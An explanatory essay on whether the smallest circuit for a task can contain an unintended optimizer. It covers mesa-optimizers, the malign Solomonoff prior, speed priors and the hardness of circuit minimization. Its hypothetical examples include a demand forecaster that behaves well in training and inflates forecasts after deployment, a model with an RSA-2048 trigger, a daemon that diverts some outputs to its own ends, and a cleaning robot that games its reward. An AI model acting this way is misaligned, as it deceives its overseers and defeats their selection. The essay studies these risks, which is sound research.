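# Can the smallest circuit for a task contain an unintended optimizer?

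## The question and the background it needs

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that turns input bits into output bits, and the minimal circuit for a task is the one that does the task with the fewest gates. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend), asked in *Open question* (May 2018) whether a minimal circuit could be an optimizer with an objective nobody intended. He suspected that it could not. The question is theoretical, since nobody can find the minimal circuit for any task of practical interest, but it grew out of a worry about machine learning.

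### What a good score shows

Engineers choose the general form of a neural network but do not write the algorithm it follows. The form is a long chain of multiplications and additions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and an automatic procedure searches for weights that score well. The usual procedure, gradient descent, runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, computes which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats. Each setting of the weights amounts to a different algorithm, so training is a search through a vast family of algorithms for one that scores well.

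The score depends only on outputs, so two algorithms that give the same outputs on every training example get the same score, even if they work very differently. The difference may only affect their outputs later, on other inputs.

Suppose a grid operator trains a network to forecast electricity demand. The *intended objective*, meaning what the people who set the task want, is accurate forecasts. One network with an excellent record might compute them from the temperature, the weekday and the season. Another might contain a routine that searches candidate forecasts for the one that will lead to the most new power stations over the coming decades. That routine is an *inner optimizer*, a part of a learned system that searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective of its own. Engineers discard inaccurate networks, and a discarded network can't lead to any new power stations.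 If the search takes this into account, it picks accurate forecasts during training and inflated ones once the operator relies on the network. A system is *deceptive* when it performs well during selection in order to be selected, and pursues another objective when conditions change.

More testing would help, but it could miss a model that misbehaves only on inputs testers cannot produce. In the discussion under *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), its author, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, described a model that behaves perfectly until it is given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody had factored the number, so no tester could have given the model that input, but the model could still recognise the factors with a single multiplication.

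Inner optimizers need not be deceptive. The standard example, in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, is natural selection, which favoured DNA that built brains. Those brains pursued goals that at first went along with reproduction, but later diverged from it as people shared ideas and became more capable. This involved no deception. The article calls an optimizer that arises in this way a "daemon", a term Christiano adopted. According to LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the article in about 2016, though Wei Dai had raised a similar idea on a mailing list in 2003. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced the current technical term, "mesa-optimizer". It also described deceptive alignment, in which the learned optimizer models the training objective well enough to pursue it as a means to a different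 goal. In his post of the same year, Hubinger used "deceptive" more widely, for any model that generalises so badly outside training that it does harm.

Yudkowsky's article lists some ways to keep such optimizers from arising, including applying too little optimization pressure to produce them and searching a space of algorithms so restricted that it contains none. Christiano instead left the space rich and asked what happens if the search always prefers the algorithm that performs the task with the least computation.

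### A small circuit

The smallest circuit for a task is the one that does it with the fewest gates. Each gate takes one or two bits and produces one. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Wires lead from the inputs through the gates to the output and never loop back.

A hallway has a switch at each end and a lamp that should light when exactly one switch is up. A circuit of four gates can control the lamp. An OR gate and an AND gate each take both switches as inputs. A NOT gate reverses the AND gate's output. A second AND gate combines the outputs of the OR and NOT gates, and its output drives the lamp. With both switches up, the OR gives 1, the first AND gives 1, and the NOT turns that into 0, so the lamp stays dark. With one switch up, the OR gives 1, the first AND gives 0, and the NOT turns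 that into 1, so the lamp lights.

The *size* of this circuit is four gates. Its *depth*, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, is three. No circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates does the job with fewer than four, so this one is minimal. Adding two NOT gates in a row just before the lamp would produce a six-gate circuit with the same behavior. Requiring the smallest circuit rules out that version.

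Minimizing size, depth or running time can favour different designs. Circuits have no loops, which is what matters here. A three-line program can repeat one line a trillion times without getting longer, but a circuit that does the same work step by step needs a new set of gates for each repetition, so it grows with the length of the computation.

### What Christiano asked

Christiano's post, which he called very informal, opens with someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and then uses it to predict the future. He pointed out that such a search might return an optimizer that predicts well only because good predictors survive, and that would use its "predictions" for other ends under other conditions. He asked, "Can the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem be a daemon?" A task here consists of some inputs, a way to score outputs and a score that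 the circuit must reach. His example was the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour to a given accuracy.

Christiano conjectured that "the fastest way to solve any particular problem doesn't involve daemons." The reason is that an optimizer which works out *that* it should do the task uses gates to reach a conclusion that a smaller circuit could have built in. He used "smallest" and "fastest" interchangeably, and later writers had to separate them.

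He did not think the answer mattered much in itself. Almost all realistic learning procedures, he wrote, strongly favour simple algorithms. One example he gave was weight sharing, in which many connections in a neural network use the same number, so there is less to specify. This differs from selecting purely for low computation. But he saw deep similarities between this question and more important ones, and he thought people had unusually strong intuitions about it, which made it a good place to develop concepts. He expected clear definitions of "daemon" and "optimization" to come out of the attempt to prove something, rather than before the work began.

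Christiano did not know whether inner optimizers were a real problem in practice. Even that uncertainty was a problem for him, because he wanted a strong argument that someone had solved alignment, and a method that merely seemed to work would not give him one.

He named three results that would count as progress. The first was a proof that minimal circuits cannot be daemons. The second was a demonstration that they can, which he said would be even more interesting. The third, more modest result was to state precisely why inner optimizers are a concern and then show that this reasoning clearly does not apply to minimal circuits. This would not prove that minimal circuits are free of daemons, but it would remove the known reason to worry about them.

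### Why short programs can contain agents

The third result presupposes a known reason to worry. Christiano's reason came from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. He was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for it, and he attributed the problem to "too much compute".

The method rests on the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a probability to every string of symbols. Take all programs that run without input on some fixed universal computer $U$. The probability of a string $x$ is then

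$$P(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. To predict the next symbol, one compares the total weight of the programs that print the data so far followed by each possible continuation. Running time appears nowhere in the formula.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the case against this prior, building on an earlier argument by Christiano. The case has four steps.

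1. The prior weighs a program by its length and ignores how long it runs.
2. A very short program can specify an entire universe with simple laws. Xu's specimen is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. He guesses at 16 bytes for the rule, a starting pattern and an instruction about which cell to read out.
3. If such a universe runs for long enough, agents that plan will appear in it. They can work out that people elsewhere rely on this prior, simulate those people's world, and send correct predictions out through the cell that the program reads.
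4. Correct predictions keep the program in contention. When a decision comes up that the agents care about, they change the output, and whoever trusts the prior acts on a prediction made to serve the agents' ends.

Step three relies on unlimited computation. The program has to run a universe from its first moment until evolution has produced a civilisation, which then has to simulate another world. The prior doesn't penalise any of this computation.

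Xu uses an analogy to explain why the shortest program for a modest job might take such a detour. In a hypothetical version of Python, the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quoted text. Python has a command, *exec*, that runs quoted text as code. So the shortest way to write almost any program in the awkward language is to type *exec* with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python in the quotes. The resulting program loses any safety feature that only the awkward language has. A simple universe with agents in it could serve as the same kind of shortcut.

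One objection is that a predictor that is right for a while and then turns harmful seems to need an extra instruction for the turn, which would make it longer than an honest predictor and so less probable. Xu replies that the program needs no such instruction because it specifies only the universe, and the agents in that universe work out for themselves the plan to predict well first and interfere later. Deception then adds nothing to the program's length, because length doesn't count computation. A circuit needs gates to carry out the agents' reasoning, so the reply does not apply to circuits as it stands.

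Even for the Solomonoff prior, the strength of the argument is uncertain. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, and that the observations of someone about to make an important decision with the prior contain at least a million bytes of information. By these estimates, the universe is a small part of what any successful program must encode. Both figures are guesses, and Xu concedes that the second is somewhat circular. The agents might also decide that the influence isn't worth the resources needed to simulate other worlds. Also, no machine can compute the prior exactly. Hubinger made this point in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) and allowed that approximations with a polynomial limit on running time could be completely fine.

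Hubinger had already given a simpler version of the argument that doesn't involve other universes. Many short programs are powerful optimizers that combine a simple objective with a simple search procedure and use a lot of computation. For a complex enough task, the simplest program that succeeds is probably one of these. Many of them would do well in training because they would gain something from being selected, even if only the chance to defect later. Most simple objectives are not the intended one, so the simplest successful program is unlikely to have the intended objective. Hubinger added that the argument does not carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning systems. The premise that the simplest solution to a hard task is a general optimizer is also an intuition, since nobody has enumerated the programs it describes.

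Both versions depend on a program of a few bits being able to run any amount of computation. In a circuit, more computation takes more gates. Directly simulating a universe for a trillion steps takes at least a trillion gates, so a circuit that does this is not the smallest if another gets the same answers with a million. This contrast is behind Christiano's conjecture, but it leaves open whether a minimal circuit might contain an optimizer that needs fewer gates than such a simulation.

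### How the discussion went

On 7 September 2019, Hubinger argued that for some tasks the minimal circuit may have to do machine learning while it runs, and that what it learns may be deceptive. He had done this work at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor. In June 2021, Christiano accepted the argument as a reasonably convincing case that minimal circuits are not safe in general. He then narrowed the question to whether the search for minimal circuits can itself be responsible for deception, or whether the fault always lies with something else, such as a careless search inside the circuit.

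Several people worked on a repair in 2022. In April, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argued for rewarding speed and simplicity together, and its author remarked in passing that he did not fully accept Hubinger's proof. In September, a researcher whom Hubinger had mentored reported on a summer spent looking for a preference that would also govern the searches inside a model. Roughly none of the attempts had worked. At the end of December, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) restricted the conjecture to tasks that do not themselves require deception, and offered further proposals.

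By early 2024 Hubinger no longer hoped that a preference for small circuits would rule out deceptive models, and he expected more from experiments than from theory. There is little later discussion of the question. In August 2026 Richard Ngo linked to Christiano's post in a retrospective on how the alignment field developed. He counts the idea of learned systems with goals of their own among the field's important early insights, but adds no new argument about circuits.

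## What makes a circuit the smallest or the fastest

Christiano used "smallest" and "fastest" interchangeably, but a circuit can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, suppose the task is to scramble a 20-bit number for 100 rounds, with each round applying the same fixed rule to the previous round's result, and then output the last bit. Suppose one round takes 200 gates, with ten of them on its longest path.

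A circuit can carry out the rounds one after another, or it can be a *lookup table*, which stores the answer to each input instead of computing it. Twenty bits allow $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ inputs. In a plain table, each input whose answer is 1 has a detector made of 19 AND gates, which recognises only that input. A tree of OR gates joins the detectors. If half the answers are 1, the table needs about 10.5 million gates. Its longest path is only 25 gates, because each level of the OR tree halves the number of signals, so 19 levels are enough to join half a million detectors.

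| Cost | Carrying out the rounds | Storing the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size (number of gates) | 20,000 | about 10.5 million |
| Depth (longest path) | 1,000 | 25 |
| Program length | a few thousand bits | over a million bits |
| Running time of the program | 100 rounds | one look-up |

The rounds give a smaller circuit and a shorter program, while the table gives a shallower circuit and a shorter running time. If the number of rounds rises to a million, the program that loops through them grows by only about 13 bits, since it only has to hold a larger number, and it is still shorter than the program for the table. But the circuit that carries out the rounds grows to 200 million gates, while the table stays the same size and is now the smaller circuit.

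Chip designers face a milder version of this choice. The simplest circuit for adding two numbers passes the carry from digit to digit, as in school arithmetic, so its depth grows with the number of digits. A quicker adder uses extra gates to work out the carries in parallel.

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger distinguishes these measures and points out that running time can mean either the largest number of steps on any input or the average over a distribution of inputs. A program that stops early on easy inputs can have a low average but a very high maximum. A circuit can't stop early in this sense, because the gates for hard inputs count towards its size even if those inputs almost never occur.

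### Length plus the logarithm of time

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, combined program length and running time in a single measure. He objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative rests on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so in phase 30 a 10-bit program gets about a million steps and a 20-bit program about a thousand. A program that needs $t$ steps therefore finishes in phase $i$ exactly when

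$$|p|+\log_2 t\le i.$$

Each extra bit of program costs one unit, and so does each doubling of the running time.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a close relative that uses this cost directly:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

This is the Solomonoff formula with each program's weight divided by $t(p,x)$, the time $p$ takes to print $x$. Schmidhuber's own prior is, up to a constant factor, the same sum with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$, which doubles the exponent's penalty on length. Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor based on their version makes only logarithmically many errors on any fixed sequence computable in polynomial time. They also proved that no algorithm computes either prior in polynomial time, which rules out direct use.

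This penalty is mild because it is logarithmic. A program that simulates a universe for $10^{60}$ steps is penalized about 200 bits, or 25 bytes, for its running time. Xu's estimate for specifying a universe with agents in it ranged from 10 to 1,000 bytes, so the time penalty is smaller than the uncertainty about the length of the description. A circuit would need gates for every step, so its size would grow with the number of steps rather than with the logarithm.

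People now use "speed prior" loosely for any selection rule that favours algorithms using less computation. Hubinger includes preferences for small circuits and for shallow ones, though one commenter on his post called this usage nonstandard.

### Results wired into the circuit

A circuit needs no gates for work that does not depend on its input. Imagine an alarm that must sound when a 20-bit input equals a fixed number $K$, which takes a trillion steps to calculate. The circuit needs an AND of the input bits that should be 1, an OR of the bits that should be 0, a NOT after the OR, and one more AND to combine the two halves. This takes at most 20 gates, whatever $K$ is, and none of them performs any part of the calculation. Someone would have to find $K$ before building the circuit, but that work does not count towards the circuit's size.

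Programs can store results too, but under a rule that penalizes length and only lightly penalizes time, a program that derives a result often scores better than one that stores it. Christiano gave an example in an exchange about speed priors. The laws of physics might take few bits to write down, while a fast approximate model of the world takes many. A short program can contain the laws and a reasoner that uses them to work out the approximate model while the program runs. This program is shorter than one that contains the whole approximate model, but its reasoner may have aims of its own.

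A steep enough penalty on computation removes that advantage. Christiano remarked that if the penalty is on circuit complexity, the model might as well have everything that does not vary with the input built in. He thought it an interesting open question whether this avoids all such problems. It at least narrows them, because an optimizer could then save gates only on work that varies with the input.

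### Tables, rules and the counting bound

Stored results still add to a circuit's size, because everything the circuit stores must be encoded in its gates and their connections. Hubinger therefore describes the number of gates as a type of description length. In a circuit with 20 inputs and 30,000 gates, each gate takes 2 bits to specify its type and 15 bits to specify the source of each of its two input wires. That is 32 bits per gate and 960,000 bits for the whole circuit.

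A function's truth table is the full list of its outputs. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) treats a small circuit as a compressed version of this table. Given $i$ as input, the circuit outputs entry number $i$, so one can read that entry without decompressing the rest.

This matters when turning a preference for small or fast algorithms into probabilities. Size alone can define a probability distribution because there are finitely many circuits of each size. Running time alone can't, as Hubinger notes, and has to be combined with something like program length. For instance, infinitely many programs finish within a hundred steps, because one can add any amount of code that never runs.

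Gate count thus reflects both program length and running time. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) states that circuit size is polynomially related to KT complexity, which adds running time to program length. Schmidhuber's cost adds only the logarithm of running time.

Counting descriptions also shows that most functions have no small circuit. A function from 20 bits to one bit assigns 0 or 1 to each of 1,048,576 inputs, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ such functions. If each gate takes 32 bits to describe, there are only about $2^{960{,}000}$ circuits with up to 30,000 gates. Even if each computed a different function, they would cover fewer than one function in $2^{88{,}000}$.

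In 1949, Claude Shannon used this kind of argument to prove that almost all functions of $n$ bits need on the order of $2^n/n$ gates, which is about 52,000 for $n=20$. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2025) calls this size "near-trivial" because lookup tables already get close to it. The plain table above is far larger, but a table whose entries share gates can approach the bound.

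A function that follows a simple rule can still have a small circuit. One example is a version of the earlier hallway with 20 switches, where the lamp should light when an odd number of them are up. The truth table of this function, called parity, has over a million entries, half of them 1. But 19 copies of the four-gate circuit for two switches, 76 gates in all, can compute it if each copy combines the result so far with one more switch. The counting argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that there are too few small circuits to compute most functions.

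Seventy-six is also the minimum, and parity is one of the few functions whose exact minimum is known. Carmosino and colleagues recount Claus-Peter Schnorr's proof that parity of $n$ bits needs $3(n-1)$ gates when NOT gates are free. Fixing any one switch in a minimal circuit makes at least three AND or OR gates superfluous. What remains must still compute parity, or its opposite, for the other switches, so the step can be repeated until one switch is left. When NOT gates count as well, every minimal circuit consists of $n-1$ four-gate blocks that each handle two signals.

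These blocks can form a chain or a balanced tree. For 20 switches, both have 76 gates, but the chain is 57 gates deep and the tree is 15. Ranking them by size would give a tie, but ranking them by depth would favor the tree.

The tree is also shallower than the plain lookup table. This qualifies Hubinger's claim that a strong enough penalty on depth or running time yields a table that memorises everything. A commenter replied that a table's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, while a circuit that only copies one input bit has constant depth. Hubinger answered that he was assuming a function too hard to compute at logarithmic depth, which he considered a mild assumption for realistic tasks. For such a function, the shallowest circuit may well be a table, and it may be enormous. The smallest circuit might be very different, though for some tasks it too will store answers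 instead of computing them.

### What "solves the task" leaves open

Which circuit is smallest depends on the standard of success, and a small change in the standard can change the circuit completely. The alarm for $K$ takes about 20 gates if it must be right on every input. But a circuit that always outputs 0 is right on all but one of the 1,048,576 inputs, so if the task requires only 99.9% accuracy averaged over all inputs, the smallest circuit never sounds the alarm. Christiano's example also sets an accuracy threshold, so its result depends on how heavily the score penalizes rare failures.

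Whether the inputs are limited in length also matters. A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of input bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira explain that handling inputs of every length therefore requires a family of circuits, one for each length. The circuits in a family can each work differently, whereas a single program of fixed length covers all cases. A lookup table can always solve a finite task, though the table may be very large. No finite table covers inputs of unlimited length, and a circuit that copies out a loop a fixed number of times cannot handle an input that needs one more repetition.

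Minimality implies nothing about how a circuit behaves on inputs outside the task. Suppose the two switches in the original hallway are never both up while the electrician tests the lamp. Then a single OR gate passes every test, so the smallest circuit has one gate instead of four. If somebody later puts both switches up, the lamp lights when it should stay dark. Nobody selected for that behaviour, which is a by-product of using three fewer gates.

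Hubinger gives a more realistic example, in which a model must predict how perfect spheres bounce in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. The shortest program would use one general rule for collisions between any two spheres. A fast program saves time by checking only neighbours, so it fails once the spheres mix. This failure can occur without an inner optimizer. He adds that circuits selected for being small should still generalise to collisions at new positions within a region, and that more varied training data would force the model to learn the rest.

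### The search for the smallest circuit

Complexity theorists study how to find minimal circuits for its own sake. In the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, the task is to decide, given a function's complete truth table and a number $s$, whether some circuit with at most $s$ gates computes the function. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on every entry of the table. But finding a circuit by trying every candidate means going through something like $2^{960{,}000}$ descriptions for 20 inputs and 30,000 gates.

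*SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) reports that no known algorithm improves significantly on such brute-force search. Soviet researchers conjectured in the 1950s that none could, and someone even claimed that this had been proved. The problem is probably hard, because Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai showed in 2000 that an efficient algorithm for it would rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which much of cryptography depends.

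Theorists would like to go further and prove that circuit minimization is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP. Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of this phenomenon, delayed publishing his results in the hope of including circuit minimization. The question is still open, as Jackman noted in a talk in March (*XOR-SE in PTIME*, 2026). A proof may be hard to find with present techniques, because Cody Murray and Ryan Williams showed that NP-hardness under the standard kind of reduction would imply a separation between two other complexity classes, which most theorists believe but nobody can prove.

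More has been proved about variants of the problem. *NP-Hardness of Circuit Minimization for Multi-Output Functions* (Ilango, Loff and Oliveira, 2020) proves that the problem is NP-hard, under randomized reductions, for functions with several output bits. This was the first such result for unrestricted circuits and functions defined on all inputs. Most computations of practical interest have many outputs, and a circuit can use the same gates for several of them, so adding up the minimum size for each output can greatly overestimate the size of the smallest circuit that computes them all.

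The variant closest to machine learning asks for the smallest circuit that fits a training set, which gives the correct outputs for only some inputs. Ilango and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard and note that earlier work in learning theory already contained a simpler proof. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hardness, again under randomized reductions, when the problem is given as a truth table that lists every input but leaves some outputs blank.

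Ilango considers his 2023 result the strongest evidence so far that the original problem is NP-hard. It concerns circuits with an extra kind of gate that evaluates a random function. He starts from an NP-hard problem, roughly, covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible, and constructs a truth table containing messages and encrypted copies of them. A circuit could store both. The intended circuit is smaller because it stores only the encrypted copies and a few secret keys, and computes a message by decrypting its copy when the input selects it. The fewest keys that suffice correspond to the fewest sets that cover the items, so anyone who could find the size of the smallest circuit could solve the covering problem.

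Later work has clarified which kinds of proof could succeed. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2024) used cryptographic assumptions to rule out one class of reductions for versions of the problem that ask only for an approximate answer. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) showed, under assumptions from cryptography and proof complexity, that several related problems are NP-hard under one kind of randomized reduction but not under a stricter kind.

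Finding a nearly minimal circuit may not be much easier than finding the smallest one. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) studies monotone circuits, which contain no NOT gates. The task is to tell whether a list of labelled examples with $n$-bit inputs can be fitted by a monotone formula of size $n$, or not even by a monotone circuit of size $n^c$. For every fixed $c>1$, this takes more than polynomial time, assuming that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms. The result does not cover circuits with NOT gates.

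No known efficient training method, including gradient descent, finds minimal circuits in general. An efficient method that did so for every list of examples could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Finding a minimal circuit can still be easy for particular tasks, such as parity, and these results don't rule out methods that find fairly small circuits for the tasks people care about. But a theorem about exactly minimal circuits would apply to trained networks only if it also held for circuits that are merely small.

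## What counts as an unintended optimizer in a circuit

A proof that minimal circuits contain no unintended optimizers would need a definition of one. Christiano called finding that definition the first and most serious difficulty with his question. *Open question* describes a daemon only loosely, as a "consequentialist" that happens to have a motive for predicting well. A consequentialist here is something that chooses its outputs for their consequences.

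The other half of the statement is easier to make exact. When someone asked which circuits were competing to be the smallest, the discussion under the post produced a formal version of a task. Fix a probability distribution $D$ over $n$-bit inputs and a function $R$ that gives every pair of input and output a score between −1 and 1. A circuit $C$ solves the task if its average score is at least zero:

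$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[R(x,C(x))]\ge 0.$$

The minimal circuit is the smallest $C$ that satisfies this inequality. The theorem still needs a definition of the property that such a circuit is supposed to lack.

### Search inside the circuit

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer by its internal structure. The system must search a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap does something useful by keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer, rather than the cap itself, did the searching.

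This definition fits programs better than circuits. A circuit has no loops, so scoring a thousand plans takes a thousand sets of gates. In a minimal circuit, these sets would share gates wherever possible, which might leave no separate part identifiable as the objective. The definition does not settle whether such a circuit still represents its objective explicitly.

Circuits of equal size can also differ in structure, as the chain and the tree for parity do. If one minimal circuit for a task runs a search and another doesn't, the answer to Christiano's question depends on whether the question is about every minimal circuit or only some.

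The paper offers a conjecture, which it describes as speculative, that no circuit of minimal size or depth can be a mesa-optimizer. Taken literally, this is too strong, because some tasks require search. Suppose the input lists the lengths of some roads, and the required output is the total length of each of ten routes, followed by the number of the shortest. Every correct circuit has to compute all ten lengths and find the shortest, so the smallest one does too. This circuit is harmless because it minimizes exactly what people asked it to minimize. A usable conjecture would have to be limited to search that serves an unintended objective.

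Restricting the conjecture in this way does not help with systems that pursue a goal without searching. The Go program AlphaGo combined a tree search with a policy network that proposes moves. The network can play at a high level on its own, but the structural definition does not count it alone as an optimizer. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, point out that a mechanical description of this network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its moves well.

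The electricity forecaster searches for the forecasts that will lead to the most new power stations. An engineer could train a second network to copy its outputs using rules of thumb instead of search. If the copy is good, the operator gets the same inflated forecasts. A proof that minimal circuits never search would not rule out the copy.

The underlying concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search is enough to make an objective coherent, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

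### Bad behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A definition based on outputs would treat the forecaster and its copy alike. Hubinger's 2019 argument uses such a definition, with a predicate (a yes-or-no test) that marks some behaviour as pathological however the model arrives at it. This makes proofs easier because circuits that compute the same function are always classified the same way, and nobody has to interpret their gates.

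A circuit can also fail the same test because of an ordinary error. The single OR gate that passes the electrician's tests wrongly lights the hallway lamp when both switches are up. If the predicate marks that as pathological, the gate fails, even though one gate is too small to contain an optimizer. Counting only harmful behaviour would not solve this, because a furnace controller might burn a house down the first time it receives a reading from a broken sensor, without pursuing any goal.

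The smallest circuit for a task often gives wrong outputs on inputs outside the task, because its outputs there are whatever saves gates. A predicate that covers all inputs would probably classify many minimal circuits as unintended optimizers even though they contain nothing resembling a goal.

One sign that a system has a goal is that it remains competent while doing the wrong thing. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of an agent trained to reach the doors of mazes in which every door is red. Its designers then put it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. The agent might run into walls, which would show only that it had failed to generalise. But if it finds an efficient route to the nearest red object, it has kept its skill at navigation and is using it to reach something other than a door.

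Telling these apart from behaviour alone requires inferring an objective from that behaviour. The paper defines a system's "behavioral objective" as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for finding a goal that would explain a system's actions, would recover. Under this definition everything has a behavioral objective, including bricks and bottle caps, because one can always invent an objective that awards 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. The definition is informative only with some limit on which objectives count.

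### More optimization than the task requires

One participant in the discussion of Christiano's question considered saying that a circuit contains a daemon if it displays more optimization than the task requires. This definition avoids naming the objective, but the same person then gave a case in which a minimal circuit would meet it for an innocent reason.

A strong chess player is playing an endgame with a million possible positions. In a fixed, randomly chosen 5% of them, the player makes a random move other than the best one. The task is to predict the player's move with 95% accuracy. A circuit that always outputs the best move meets this standard. A circuit that also predicted the blunders would have to encode which 50,000 positions they occur in and which move the player makes in each. With about 32 legal moves per position, that takes over half a million bits, or more than 16,000 gates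 at 32 bits per gate. The smallest circuit leaves the blunders out, so it plays better chess than the player it predicts.

The player wins less often than the circuit, so game results would distinguish the two, but this task scores matching moves and ignores who wins.

The example also shows that "requires" is ambiguous. It could mean the amount of optimization in the smallest circuit that solves the task, in which case no minimal circuit can exceed it and the conjecture is true by definition. It could also mean the least optimization in any circuit that solves the task. The chess predictor exceeds that amount, because a circuit that copies the blunders solves the task with less optimization. That circuit is larger, so preferring small circuits leads to the one that optimizes more than the task requires.

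A score threshold can also leave room for excess. Another participant imagined that the best circuit without a daemon reaches 97% accuracy, while one with a daemon could reach 99%. The daemon could then deliver 98% and use 1% of the inputs for its own purposes, without waiting for unfamiliar conditions. Someone questioned in reply why it would take that risk, since delivering the full 99% would make it more likely to survive selection. In a search for the smallest circuit that scores at least 98%, the lost accuracy doesn't count against the diversion, but the gates needed to carry it out do.

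Ties between acceptable outputs are even harder to classify. Suppose a salesman starts from home, visits towns B, C and D, and returns. A simple solver goes through the six possible orders alphabetically, computes the length of each, and replaces its current best only when it finds a shorter one. Every round trip has the same length in both directions, so at least two orders always tie for shortest, and the solver keeps the one listed first. It can therefore output only BCD, BDC or CBD. It never sends the salesman to D first, and two of its three possible answers begin with B.

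An observer might conclude that the solver prefers B and avoids D. If the solver replaced its current best whenever a new order was at least as short, the apparent preference would be reversed. The commenter who raised the travelling salesman concluded that nearly any deterministic algorithm looks like a daemon if people are indifferent between some of its possible solutions. A generator of large primes could show a similar bias if it tried only numbers of a special form because they are quicker to test.

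The solver's bias needs no extra gates, because the solver has to break ties between equally short tours somehow. An optimizer that broke those ties by predicting how each tour would affect the towns would need extra gates for the predictions. We can therefore distinguish the two cases by counting gates, though comparing their outputs might not be enough.

### Goals that stand in for the task

In the discussion of Christiano's question, Wei Dai raised a case that does not depend on ties or noise. Christiano had attributed the daemons in Solomonoff induction to too much computation and had mentioned human evolution as another example of daemons. Wei Dai replied that in evolution the cause seems to be too little computation. A human who aimed only to maximize reproductive fitness would not have had enough computing power to work out how. Evolution instead gave people goals that served fitness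 in the ancestral environment, such as eating tasty food and making friends.

He then applied this to circuits. Suppose someone wants the smallest circuit that maximizes fitness as well as humans do in some range of environments. To save gates, a designer would have the circuit pursue the useful subgoals directly instead of deriving them from fitness each time. But the circuit would still pursue them in other environments, where they might no longer serve fitness, so it would be a daemon. Christiano agreed with the basic point and called it important.

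*Risks from Learned Optimization* later gave the same consideration a more general form. When training selects goals that are good proxies for the score, the model does not have to work out at run time how events affect the score. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. It would also need an inborn model of DNA, because it could not learn from its senses that DNA exists. Proxy goals therefore reduce both description length and computation, each of which requires gates in a circuit. The paper calls a penalty on running time a double-edged sword because it may make inner optimizers rarer but favours proxy goals in those that do arise.

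Eli, another participant in the discussion, was less sure that the indirect goals save any space. He imagined a mammal-like brain built from the same neural machinery as a human's but aimed directly at spreading its genes. Goals seemed to him to take up almost no space in a brain, so he had no strong intuition about which brain would be smaller. He also knew of no good reason why indirect goals should work better than direct ones. Evolution may have used indirect goals only because of limits on how it searches.

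The argument about saved computation gives a possible reason, though Eli's hypothetical brain could avoid much of the computation by storing the conclusions. For example, it might store the rule that pain usually lowers fitness instead of deriving it. But it would still need a representation of fitness and a way to detect when a stored rule no longer promotes it. The rules always work well enough in the environments the task covers, so this machinery adds gates without improving the score. The smallest circuit would keep the rules and leave out the machinery, though how many gates that saves is unknown.

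Christiano responded to Wei Dai by distinguishing two kinds of daemon according to how their objective relates to the task.

An *upstream optimizer* pursues something that causes good performance on the task in the training environment. Its objective is an easily computed stand-in for the intended one, just as tasty food is a stand-in for evolutionary fitness. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This keeps the floor clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.

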